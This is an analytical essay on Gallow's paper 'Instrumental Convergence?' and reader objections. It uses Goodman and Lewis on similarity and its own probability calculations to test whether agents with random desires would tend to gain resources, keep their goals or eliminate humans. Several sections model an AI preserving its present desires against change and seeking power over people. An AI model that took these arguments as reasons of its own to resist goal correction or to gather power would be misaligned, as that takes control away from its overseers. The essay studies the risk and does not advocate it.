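Continuity can also be too easy to satisfy. Gallow assumes that there are finitely many worlds. If no two of them are at distance zero, we can choose a δ smaller than the smallest distance between any two. No world then has another within δ of it, so every value function is continuous. Even the threshold agent's values are continuous if we record lengths only to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre. They also satisfy a Lipschitz bound, with an L of 1,000 per millimetre. In a finite model, then, assuming that values are continuous, or that some L exists, rules out no value function. The assumption has to specify a particular L to rule any out.

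Even a Lipschitz bound with a specific L can fail to rule out any agent if we choose the distance measure badly. If we define the distance between two outcomes as the difference between the agent's values for them, every agent satisfies the bound with L equal to 1. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays then counts as valuing similar outcomes similarly, because this definition places a future with agony on Monday far from one with agony on Tuesday. So we have to choose the measure independently of the values that the bound is supposed to constrain.

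A physical description of the world gives us such a measure only after we make some choices. In the discussion under *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of Gallow's paper, a reader proposed describing the world by 1,000 numbers at each of a million moments and drawing the agent's value function at random from functions of those numbers. We could then compare two worlds number by number, but somebody has to choose the 1,000 numbers and decide how large a change in temperature, for example, counts as equal to a given change in position. Whether two worlds are close can depend on these choices.

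Petersen raises the same difficulty for the person giving a machine its goal. We might show the machine a paperclip and tell it to make as many things like that as possible. Petersen asks whether "like" refers to the clip's history, or to the dust on its surface. Neither the clip nor the word "like" settles this.

### Goodman and Lewis on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the difficulty was general. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", Goodman (2020) considers the suggestion that two things are more similar the more properties they share. If belonging to any given group of things counts as a property, then any two things in a universe of n things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. That is 2 properties when there are three things, and 256 when there are ten. By this count every pair is equally similar,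 so a row of paperclips is as similar to a kettle as it is to a second row of paperclips.

Even if we count only the important properties, similarity depends on who is comparing, because different properties are important to different people. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may sort the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owners by destination. Similarity can be unclear even along a single dimension. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but it isn't obviously more similar to the D.

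Goodman adds that once we say in what respect two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". "These bags are similar in weight" means only that they weigh about the same. If we specify the respect in "similar outcomes have similar values", we get claims such as "outcomes with about the same number of paperclips have about the same value". This claim is clear, but it is false of an agent that cares about the length of the clips and not their number. Whichever respect we choose, we assume something about what the agent cares about.

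Goodman makes a related point about prediction that is relevant to correlation. When we estimate how an agent values some outcomes from how it values others, we are reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman says that the future will certainly resemble the past in some way, since we can draw many curves through any set of points on a graph, and each leads to a different next point. We can't use similarity to decide which curve to follow. He suspects that our habits of prediction shape our judgments of similarity more than the other way round.

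David Lewis answered the argument from counting groups by holding that some properties are more natural than others, though he agreed that there is a property for every set of possible things. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give an example he would probably accept: negative charge is a far more natural property than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. The more natural a property is, the more it contributes to similarity among the things that have it. Two rows of paperclips share natural properties of shape, mass and composition that neither shares with a kettle, so the rows are objectively more similar to each other than to the kettle.

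Some philosophers object that this projects human concerns onto the world. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes it, the properties we call natural are just the ones that suit our interests and practices. This would be a particular problem for a counting argument, because Yudkowsky drew his map of possible minds to stop people from guessing a machine's motives from their own, and a measure of distance based on human interests would bring those motives back into the argument.

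Even if Lewis is right about similarity, an agent's values need not follow it. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is supposed to be a more natural property than being a cappuccino. Yet people in cafés care a good deal about which drinks are cappuccinos, and they are not mistaken about chemistry or thought irrational for it.

Lewis's proposal may still help us guess what an agent values. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Natural Properties*, list among his theses the idea that more natural properties have simpler definitions. If agents are more likely to end up with goals that are simple to define, natural properties will turn up in their goals more often than chance would suggest. But that condition is a claim about how agents come by their goals, and it doesn't follow from anything about similarity.

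### Lengths, promises and lottery numbers

Suppose an agent has a million paperclips and values an outcome by the fraction of them that are at least 30 mm long. If every clip is exactly 30 mm long, the value is 1. Shortening each clip by a thousandth of a millimetre reduces the value to 0. These outcomes are very close if distance is the largest change in any clip's length, so the function has a huge jump under that measure. If distance is instead the difference in the number of clips that qualify, the outcomes are a million clips apart, and the function satisfies a Lipschitz bound with an L of one millionth per clip.

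This goal is coherent. Petersen's example of an incoherent goal is one that both demands and prohibits paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres. A goal that only prohibits them has an equally exact limit, but an agent can pursue it without contradiction. We may find the limit as arbitrary as the altruist's one mile, but a Humean would not call it irrational.

The threshold may not be visible in the agent's behaviour. If its ruler has a typical error of 0.1 mm (a normal distribution with that standard deviation), a clip that measures 29.95 mm has about a 31 per cent chance of qualifying, and one that measures 30.05 mm about 69 per cent. The agent will therefore give up a little more for a clip with a slightly longer reading, much as a graded agent would. With a ruler a hundred times as accurate, the same agent, with the same goal, will treat the first clip as worthless and the second as perfect.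 So a gradual response to small differences doesn't show that an agent values the outcomes themselves in a gradual way.

A promise can create a threshold that isn't arbitrary. If someone has promised to return a ladder by midnight, it could arrive one second before or one second after, and a film of the two deliveries would look almost the same. A neighbour who only wants to use the ladder in the morning won't care which happens. But somebody who cares about keeping promises may care a lot, because the promise is kept only in the first case. We can say that this person values two close outcomes very differently, or that the outcomes were never close because they differ in a respect that matters. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, and choosing between them means choosing a measure of distance.

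A lottery ticket that is off by one digit wins nothing, but winning and losing are not similar outcomes, even when the tickets are similar. An outcome includes everything that follows from the draw, so the future in which the ticket wins also contains a new house and a different career. Even the similarity of the tickets depends on the measure. If the winning number is 482913, then 482914 and 982913 are both off by one digit, but the first is off by one unit and the second by half a million. If the organisers cancelled the prize, so that the futures differed by one printed digit and little else, few people would care which number was on the ticket. A small difference at one moment can cause large ones later, and an agent that responds to it may have an entirely smooth value function.

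We can remove the complication by imagining an agent that wants a particular six-digit number on a screen for its own sake, and values every other number at 0. Its preferences are transitive, and it can maximise expected utility as well as any other agent. If we think each of the million numbers is equally likely to be its favourite, then learning that it doesn't want 482914 gives us no more evidence about 482913 than about 000007. The agent with the unknown length threshold also has a sharp jump in its value function, but we can predict its value for one outcome from its value for a close one, which we can't do for this agent.

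### An assumption about which agents to expect

A counting argument is about what we should expect from an agent we know little about, so it depends on whether the agent's values for different outcomes are correlated and doesn't require continuity. Even if all the agents we are likely to meet have sharp thresholds, it could still be a mistake to treat their values for different outcomes as independent.

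Readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* thought independence was a mistake. One found it counterintuitive because worlds can share features, and another suggested using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that lets us choose how strongly the values of any two outcomes vary together. In the same discussion, Gallow reasonably asked anyone who objected to his distribution to say which one he should use instead. Since the axioms of expected utility allow every pattern of values, the objectors have to argue that independence gives too much probability to agents who value similar outcomes differently, not that such agents are impossible.

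Limits on memory provide part of the reason to expect similar outcomes to have similar values. A machine with a finite memory can't store a separate, unrelated number for each of a trillion trillion outcomes, so it must use some rule that covers many outcomes at once. But a short rule can still give similar outcomes very different values. "At least 30 mm long" and "an even number of thousandths of a millimetre long" are both short rules, but the second gives opposite values to every two neighbouring lengths. If we knew that an agent used either this second rule or its odd-numbered counterpart, we could infer from its valuing one length that it placed no value on the next. So we also need some reason to think that agents are more likely to acquire a goal like the length threshold than one like the even-numbered rule.

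## Random desires when every outcome is valued independently

Even if learning an agent's value for one outcome tells us nothing about its value for any other, we can predict something about its choices. Gallow works out these predictions to test Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. He counts an act as "convergent" if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n acts. This is a weak standard, since an act with a 12 per cent chance passes when there are ten acts, even though the agent will probably choose a different one.

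### Drawing a value function at random

Gallow holds the decision fixed, including how likely each act is to lead to each outcome, and draws the value function at random, subject to three conditions.

1. Common mean: we expect the same value, μ, for every outcome.
2. Symmetry: for any outcome, a value at least x above μ is as likely as a value at least x below it.
3. Independence: learning the values of some outcomes tells us nothing about the values of the others.

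We could meet all three conditions by drawing a separate number for each outcome, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. In that case μ is 0.5. The conditions also allow the values of some outcomes to vary more than those of others.

Gallow bases the conditions on the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that if intelligence doesn't favour some desires over others, our probabilities shouldn't either. But we can treat all outcomes alike without making their values independent, as Tarsney does with a weaker condition. Independence also makes orderly preferences very improbable. Suppose the outcomes are ten rows of paperclips, with lengths from one to ten, and their values are independent draws from the same distribution. The chance that the agent prefers the longer row in every comparison is 1 in 3,628,800. Gallow's milk deliverer, which always prefers an earlier delivery, would be just as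 improbable with ten possible delivery times.

He adds a technical condition, which implies that no exact value has a positive probability. Together with independence, this means that two outcomes have zero probability of having exactly the same value. So if we list two interchangeable outcomes separately, we are certain that the agent isn't indifferent between them, whichever standard makes them interchangeable.

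### Choosing between two acts

Gallow's first two propositions concern which choices are possible. Proposition 1 is that if acts A and B give different probabilities to the outcomes, infinitely many value functions favour A and infinitely many favour B. To find one that favours A, we pick a set of outcomes that A makes more probable than B does, and give those outcomes a value of 1 and the rest 0. Each act's expected utility is then its probability of leading to one of the outcomes we picked, which is higher for A.

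Gallow gets infinitely many functions by replacing 1 and 0 with any other two numbers in the same order. These all represent the same preferences, since they differ only in scale and zero point. But A is still favoured if we change individual values slightly, so with three or more outcomes, infinitely many different sets of preferences also favour A.

According to Proposition 2, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many value functions make that act better than every alternative. One such function assigns 1 to every outcome in which the agent performs the act and 0 to all others, so no other act can lead to an outcome worth 1.

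In a small-world decision, an act may have no chance of being the agent's sole favourite. Suppose an agent can choose any one of three outcomes for certain, or a lottery that gives each a one-in-three chance. The lottery's expected utility is the average of the three values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Gallow notes that in the grand-world version of such a decision, the agent might prefer the lottery because it likes not knowing what the future holds.

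According to Proposition 3, an agent whose value function meets the three conditions is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but we can also see why the result holds by reflecting every value around μ. If μ is 0.5, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.6. Symmetry and independence make the reflected function exactly as likely as the original, and the reflection reverses every comparison of expected utilities. Each value function that ranks A above B therefore has an equally likely reflection that ranks B above A.

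This is true in every one-off decision between two acts, however complicated, and in small-world decisions. If a machine must either seize a power station or leave it alone, and we know only that its desires meet Gallow's conditions, the chance that it seizes the station is one half.

With three or more acts, being equally likely to win each pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee that every act is equally likely to be the favourite. In the small-world example, the lottery beats each act with a guaranteed outcome half the time, but it never beats all three at once.

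### Acts that leave less to chance

To compare more than two acts, Gallow looks at how uncertain we are about each act's expected utility. We expect every act to be worth μ, but some acts could turn out to be worth much more or much less than that. If each outcome's value has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how widely it varies), its variance is σ². An outcome with probability p contributes p times its value to the act's expected utility, and the variance of that contribution is p²σ². Because the values are independent, we can add the variances:

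variance of EU(A) = σ² · Σ P_A(W)²,

and the standard deviation is the square root of this,

σ · √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The square root is largest when one outcome is certain, and it shrinks as the act spreads its probability over more outcomes.

| The act's possible results | Standard deviation of its expected utility |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | σ |
| Two outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91σ |
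| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.71σ |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.5σ |
| A hundred equally likely outcomes | 0.1σ |

An act with a hundred equally likely results has an expected utility close to μ because the results the agent likes and dislikes nearly cancel out, while an act with one certain result has an expected utility equal to that result's value, good or bad. In Gallow's terms, an act "leaves less up to chance" when the sum of the squared probabilities of its results is higher.

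Proposition 4 adds the assumption that every outcome's value comes from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). In a grand-world decision, the agent is then more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance, provided that the other acts stay the same. To be the best of several acts with the same average, an act needs an unusually high expected utility. Acts that leave less to chance reach high values more often because their expected utilities have a wider spread. They are also more likely to be the worst option, but this doesn't affect the choice, because the agent chooses only the best.

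Gallow illustrates this with three acts whose bell curves have the same centre and different widths. The agent has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the act with the widest curve, 33 per cent for the next and 29 per cent for the narrowest. If any two of the acts are compared, each is still equally likely to be the better one.

He doubts that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own cognition can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance than the alternatives. If the agent is very disruptive, its survival could make the future less predictable than its destruction would. Even if the world would be more predictable without humans, a plan to eliminate them might depend on how they respond at each stage, which is hard to foresee.

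Proposition 5 sets a minimum. In a grand-world decision with n acts, the agent's chance of choosing any given act is at least

1/2^(n−1).

By Proposition 3, an act has an even chance of beating each rival. If these contests were independent, it would beat all n − 1 rivals with probability (1/2)^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. The actual probability is at least this high, because beating one rival is evidence that an act's expected utility is high, so its chance of beating the next is at least one half. This bound doesn't require a normal distribution, but it does require that different acts never lead to the same outcome.

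The lottery shows how much that requirement matters. In the small-world version, the agent never strictly prefers the lottery to all three certain acts. If each outcome includes the act that led to it, there are six outcomes instead of three, and the lottery's three possible results differ from those of the certain acts. If the values of the six outcomes are independent and normally distributed, the agent chooses the lottery about 19 per cent of the time.

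### Splitting one result into a hundred

Suppose an agent can make a row of paperclips, make a heap of staples or leave a field empty. Each act has one certain result, and the agent's values for the three results are independent draws from the same distribution. By symmetry, the agent chooses each act with probability one third.

Now suppose we describe the first result more finely, dividing the paperclips into a hundred possible arrangements that are equally likely and outside the agent's control. If the values of the arrangements are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility falls from σ to 0.1σ. The act is then almost certain to be worth about μ, so the agent prefers it only if the staples and the field are both worth less than about μ. Each is worth less than μ half the time, and both are a quarter of the time, so the agent prefers the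 act with a probability of about a quarter (25.2 per cent when calculated exactly).

The effect is very different if the agent can choose the arrangement itself, because it then has a hundred acts that produce paperclips.

| How we describe the paperclips | Chance of paperclips | Chance of staples | Chance of an empty field |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A hundred arrangements, and chance picks one | 25.2% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
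| A hundred arrangements, and the agent picks one | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the second row, we have only described one result in more detail than the others. The physical situation and the agent's control over it are the same. If we split each of the three results into a hundred arrangements that chance selects, every spread shrinks by the same factor and each act's probability returns to one in three. With only two acts, splitting makes no difference, because the odds are even under any description (Proposition 3).

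The drop to 25 per cent depends on the agent valuing each arrangement independently. If it valued all hundred arrangements equally, their values couldn't cancel out, and it would still choose paperclips one time in three.

This result also depends on the normal distribution. Suppose each outcome's value is almost always very close to 0, but has a 1 per cent chance of being near 100 and a 1 per cent chance of being near −100. This distribution can satisfy all three of Gallow's conditions for random sampling. With a hundred arrangements, there is about a 35 per cent chance that more of them are worth about 100 than about −100. When that happens, the paperclips usually beat the staples and the field, which are probably both worth about 0. The agent now chooses paperclips about 42 per cent of the time, even though that act leaves the most to chance. Without an assumption about the shape of the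 distribution, we can't conclude that an agent with random desires prefers predictable acts.

### The same paperclips by two routes

Gallow thinks that discussions of superintelligence should use grand-world decisions, although many formal studies of instrumental convergence start from small-world ones. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity's atoms into something else. If our model records only the final result, we assume without argument that the machine doesn't mind the interruption.

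This is a good reason to let an agent care about how it gets a result. But when Gallow combines grand-world decisions with independence, he also assumes that the agent's value for a row of paperclips obtained one way is no evidence about its value for the same row obtained another way. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the two differ by more than 0.1 in 81 per cent of cases.

Suppose an agent can get the same paperclips from either of two suppliers, and we learn that it values the paperclips from the first at 0.9. We would normally expect it to value those from the second at about 0.9 too, and perhaps to choose the nearer supplier. But if the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, there is a 90 per cent chance that it values the second supplier's paperclips less, and a 50 per cent chance that it values them at less than 0.5.

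Independence also changes our prediction for the agent that can stop now with its row of paperclips or gain resources and choose among three final scenes later. If we record only the final scene, there are three values, because the row of paperclips is one of the three scenes. The agent strictly prefers to gain resources if the paperclips aren't its favourite, and is indifferent if they are. If we record the history and draw four independent values from the same distribution, stopping is the best of the four outcomes a quarter of the time.

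| | Final scene only | History as well |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly prefers to gain resources | 67% | 75% |
| Indifferent | 33% | 0% |
| Strictly prefers to stop | 0% | 25% |

In the right-hand column, a quarter of agents turn down free resources because they strictly prefer the paperclips they could have had without the resources. A few agents might well object to gaining resources, but under independence this objection plays the same role in the agent's choice as a preference for paperclips over an empty field.

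Readers also objected to independence when Gallow posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a forum in June 2023. When one reader doubted that the model corresponded to reality, Gallow replied that the distribution over desires was the part he could see room to object to. He had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis.

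The independence assumption seems less charitable than Gallow intended. An agent that wants paperclips benefits from resources because it values the paperclips they buy about as much as the ones it could have had anyway. If the two values are unrelated, resources still give the agent more outcomes to choose from, but we can no longer assume they help it get more of what it already wants.

### Decisions with several stages

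Power and resources usually matter because of what an agent can do with them later, so Gallow also considers decisions with several stages. He distinguishes two ways of making such decisions. An agent using sophisticated choice (which is unrelated to sophisticated preferences) works out what it would do at the last stage, treats that as settled, and reasons backwards to the present. An agent using resolute choice picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another act looks better later.

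Gallow's example is a machine that wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a perfect predictor studied its program and gave it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the machine would hand over one at the second stage. At the first stage, the machine can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it doesn't, it will hear the prediction and then have no reason to hand over the one paperclip.

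Gallow supposes that the machine chooses whatever act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. A sophisticated machine foresees that it would refuse to hand over the paperclip if it knew the prediction, and that the predictor would therefore have given it nothing. So it gives up the 90 paperclips, hands over one more without knowing the prediction, and expects to finish with 9. A resolute machine keeps the 90, hands over the one as planned, and finishes with 99. A machine that can bind its future self to a plan does the same.

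For resolute agents, we can apply Propositions 3 to 5 to complete plans instead of single acts. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. If it reaches the last day, it has to take the last prize. There are ten plans, one for each prize, and only one takes the first. If the values are independent and come from the same distribution, the resolute agent waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time. A sophisticated agent does too, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

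Gallow concludes that agents of both kinds tend, other things being equal, to favour choices that allow more choices later. But this tendency isn't a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play the first round than to decline it.

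We can calculate how much more likely this is in a short version of the game. If there is only one round, Proposition 3 gives even odds. If there are at most two rounds, and the values of all the outcomes are independent and normally distributed, the agent plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time. Gallow supposes that a resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any plan. The agent would then play the first round two times in three, since two of the three plans begin with a round of roulette. But those two plans share the outcome in which the agent dies in the first round, so the three plans aren't equally likely even when the values of the outcomes are independent.

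In this game, the agent is as likely to value being dead above being alive as the reverse. It prefers to play only because it will have an extra choice if it survives.

The same reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present desires. In Gallow's example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about getting a or b, keeping its desires never makes it worse off, and makes it better off half the time, when it prefers b. If it may also care about whether its desires change, there are three outcomes to compare, which are a with new desires, a with its present desires, and b with its present desires. When their values are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires allows the best outcome two-thirds of the time.

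Gallow doesn't claim that this holds in every decision. He imagines an agent for which changing its goals is the best way to achieve them. The agent wants only to press a left-hand button, but doing so changes its goal to pressing a right-hand button, and pressing that one changes the goal back.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, Gallow's result describes only what happens when an agent uses its present desires to judge both keeping its goals and giving them up.

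Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, having more choices later and keeping one's desires. He thinks they give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe, partly because a bias towards an act can still leave that act very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. It is also unclear whether eliminating humans would give an agent more choices, since other agents often force one to make decisions.

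### Complete plans and first steps

Jeremy Gillen raised a different objection, which also appears in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*. He said that Proposition 3 concerns one-off decisions, whereas instrumental convergence is about an agent putting itself in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that he had extended the results to decisions with several stages. Given any two complete plans, a resolute agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one.

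Gillen accepted this but thought it answered the wrong question. He compared a plan that makes a million small changes to the world with a plan that first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random value function is equally likely to favour either of these two plans. But almost every agent's best plan could still begin by improving technology, because different agents can have different best plans.

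Gallow is right that equal odds between plans don't imply equal odds between first steps. In his prize example, any two of the ten plans have equal odds, yet nine of them begin by waiting.

Gallow had already described two opposing biases in such cases. If gaining technology gives the agent more choices later, more plans begin that way, so it is a more likely first step. But if those plans have less predictable results, each is less likely to be the favourite. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the environment Gillen described.

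Gillen then proposed a version without either bias. The agent knows exactly what each act will do, and it has the same number of acts whether or not it improves its technology. An ordinary change moves one of the numbers that describe the world by 0.01, while a change with better technology moves it by 0.1. Gillen thought the larger changes would then have a clear advantage, though he acknowledged that this depended somewhat on the distribution over desires.

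What an agent with random desires is likely to do depends a great deal on the distribution those desires are drawn from. Suppose the agent always has the same number of available acts, and outcomes record its whole history, so that every complete plan leads to a different outcome. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, every plan is equally likely to be the best. Since equal numbers of plans begin with each possible first step, the agent is no more likely to start by improving its technology than by making any particular small change.

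The larger changes help only if the value of an outcome is related to the values of similar ones. An agent that wants one of the numbers to be as high as possible can raise it ten times as fast with better technology, and this gain far outweighs the single step needed to improve the technology. If values are independent, the agent is no more likely to want an outcome in which the number is higher. Gillen's distinction between plans and first steps is correct whatever we assume about desires, but his claim that most agents would begin with technology requires values that are not independent.

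## Random desires when similar outcomes get similar values

We can drop the assumption of independence by drawing the value function from a Gaussian process, as Gillen and another reader suggested in the discussion under *Instrumental Convergence?*.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. To draw one, we first draw a value for one outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. We then draw a value for a second outcome from a bell curve whose centre depends on the first value. If the correlation ρ between the two values is 0.9 and the first is 2σ above μ, the second curve is centred 1.8σ above μ and has a standard deviation of only 0.44σ. If ρ is 0, the second curve is the same as the first, whatever the first value was. We draw each later value the same way, using all the earlier ones.

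To specify the process, we have to say how strongly the values of each pair of outcomes vary together. A common choice makes the correlation depend on the distance d between them:

ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is a length that we choose. Suppose the outcomes are paperclips of different lengths and ℓ is 10 mm. The correlation is then 0.995 for clips 1 mm apart, 0.61 for clips 10 mm apart and 0.01 for clips 30 mm apart. An agent drawn from this process might like short clips and long ones and dislike those in between, but it will seldom care much about a single millimetre. Choosing ℓ and the measure of distance is an assumption about what agents care about, as Goodman's objections to similarity would lead us to expect.

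Gallow treats values as independent and Gillen gives no figures, so we did the calculations below ourselves. We use normal distributions with the same μ and σ for every outcome.

### One act against another

An act's expected utility is a sum with one term for each outcome, P_A(W) · V(W). The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. If K(W, W′) is the covariance between the values of W and W′, then

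variance of EU(A) = Σ Σ P_A(W) · P_A(W′) · K(W, W′) = pᵀKp.

On the right, p is the list of the act's probabilities and K is the table of covariances. If the values are independent, every off-diagonal entry of K is 0, and the expression reduces to σ² times the sum of the squared probabilities, as before.

Correlation between the values of outcomes greatly weakens the bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Consider an act that leads to one of a hundred arrangements of paperclips, chosen by chance. Its expected utility has a standard deviation of 0.1σ if the arrangements' values are independent, but 0.95σ if every pair of values has a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, the agent's chance of choosing this act over staples and an empty field rises from 25.2 per cent to 32.9 per cent, almost the one in three that we get by treating the paperclips as a single outcome. The act still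 leaves the arrangement to chance, but the agent cares much less which arrangement it gets.

A choice between two acts stays even whatever we put in K. The difference between their expected utilities is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) · V(W).

Each act's probabilities add up to 1, so the mean of this difference is μ − μ = 0. The difference is also normally distributed, so it is as likely to be positive as negative, unless it is always 0, in which case the agent is indifferent. So Gallow's even odds for two acts don't require the outcomes' values to be independent, and anyone who thinks that similarity favours one act over another needs a case with a third option, or with an act that gives the agent a further choice.

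### Two buses and a car

Suppose an agent can choose any of three outcomes for certain. Two are similar, with a correlation of ρ, and the third is unrelated to both. The third is best if its value exceeds both of the others. Each of these two differences has a variance of 2σ², and their covariance is (1 + ρ)σ², so the correlation between them is (1 + ρ)/2. A standard formula for the chance that two correlated normal variables are both positive then gives

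P(unrelated option is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

| Correlation between the similar options | Chance that the unrelated option is best | Chance for each similar option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 (if ties are broken at random) |

The similar options mostly compete with each other. If the agent dislikes one, it probably dislikes the other too, so the second adds little to the chance that the agent chooses either.

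Economists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model in which each option has a fixed weight, and the probability that a person chooses it is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on offer. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus. If the bus company adds a red bus with the same weight, the model gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the car's probability falls from one half to one third even though the new bus differs only in colour. Gérard Debreu objected to this in 1960. As Blavatskyy (2023) puts the example in *Debreu's choice model*, adding an essentially identical bus should leave the car's probability unchanged and halve the blue bus's.

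The error comes from the same assumption as Gallow's. The multinomial logit, a model that economists often use to predict how people travel, gives each option a known value plus a random term for everything the modeller can't see, and draws these terms independently. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a textbook section on choice models, explains that the ratio between the probabilities of two options therefore can't depend on what else is available. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden 1976), a survey of Luce's model and related ones, gives particular attention to independence. Letting the random terms for the two buses vary together produces something like our table, in which the car keeps nearly all of its original share.

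### A hundred versions of one option

The same thing happens on a larger scale when an agent has many versions of one option. Suppose it can pick any of n arrangements of paperclips, or a heap of staples. We can write the value of arrangement i as

V_i = μ + σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · E_i),

where Z is a random number that all the arrangements share and E_i belongs to arrangement i alone. The agent can pick the arrangement with the highest E_i, but it gets the same Z whichever one it picks. If ρ is 0.9, the part it can choose contributes only a tenth of the variance.

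| Arrangements of paperclips | Chance of paperclips if values are independent | If the correlation is 0.9 | If all arrangements have the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 77% | 50% |

When values are independent, the chance of staples is roughly inversely proportional to the number of arrangements. At a correlation of 0.9, increasing the number of arrangements from a hundred to a thousand raises the chance of paperclips by only five percentage points.

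On average, the best of a hundred arrangements whose values have a correlation of 0.9 is 0.79σ better than a typical outcome, while the best of three unrelated options is 0.85σ better. So an agent whose desires we don't know would on average do slightly better with the three unrelated options than with the hundred arrangements.

This also affects the argument about what the agent ultimately wants. If the alternatives are an empty universe and a hundred arrangements of paperclips whose values have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, a future that is good for humans has about a 21 per cent chance of being the agent's favourite, compared with 1 per cent under independence. That isn't reassuring, and adding more distinct alternatives would lower the chance further. But dividing one alternative more finely lowers it much less than it would under independence.

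### The two rows of paperclips again

We can now return to the agent that either stops with its row of paperclips or gains resources and then chooses among three scenes. If the two rows have a correlation of ρ and the other values are independent, the chance that the agent strictly prefers to stop is

1/6 + arcsin(√(1 − ρ) / 2) / 2π.

This share is 25 per cent when ρ is 0, 19 per cent when it is 0.9 and 17 per cent when it is 0.99. It never falls below one in six as long as the two values can differ at all, because paperclips are the favourite scene of about a third of agents, and half of those agents will slightly prefer the row without the resources, however close the two values are.

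If the two rows always have exactly the same value, then two-thirds of agents prefer to gain resources and the rest are indifferent, just as when we record only the final scene. If gaining resources takes even a little effort, the indifferent third all stop, compared with the quarter of agents that stop when the values are independent.

This may seem backwards, because treating the rows alike was supposed to help the case for gaining resources. Under independence, the later choice gives the agent three new outcomes, any of which might be better than the row it has. If it values the rows equally, only two of the three can be improvements, and agents that already have what they want most gain nothing from choosing again.

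Gallow makes a related objection to defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. *Instrumental Convergence?* compares the value of power in this sense to the value of cost-free birthday candles, and nobody concludes from the value of such candles that superintelligent machines will collect them. In our example, the third of agents who want paperclips have no objection to cost-free resources, but they have no reason to make any effort to get them.

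Resources that make the row more secure help these agents. Suppose an agent that stops now has a one-in-five chance that the wind will blow the clips away and leave an empty field, while an agent with resources can protect whatever scene it chooses. There are now five outcomes, because the empty field can also come about with or without the resources.

| How the agent values the same scene with and without resources | Strictly prefers to stop if the row is safe | Strictly prefers to stop if the row is at risk |
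|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 22% |
| With a correlation of 0.9 | 19% | 12% |
| Equally | 0%, with 33% indifferent | 0%, with nobody indifferent |

In the bottom row, every agent strictly prefers to gain resources if doing so has no downside. Agents that want paperclips then get them for certain instead of four times in five, and agents that want something else can get it. They would decline only if the downside outweighed the benefit. Under independence, the risk barely matters, because protecting the row after gaining resources doesn't protect anything the agent was likely to want.

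If similar outcomes get similar values, there is less reason to expect an agent to prefer a choice just because it leads to many options that resemble one another, and more reason to expect it to prefer a choice that lets it reach the same ends more reliably. Many informal arguments for instrumental convergence appeal to this kind of reliability, including Bostrom's claim that resources help with a wide range of goals.

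### Larger changes with the same number of choices

In Gillen's model, an agent can make small changes to the 1,000 numbers that describe the world, and it can also make its later actions more effective. It can become more intelligent to predict the results of its actions more precisely, develop technology to make larger or different kinds of changes, or spend resources to gain more control later. Gillen thought it clear that most agents with value functions drawn from a Gaussian process would do these things early and use the extra power afterwards.

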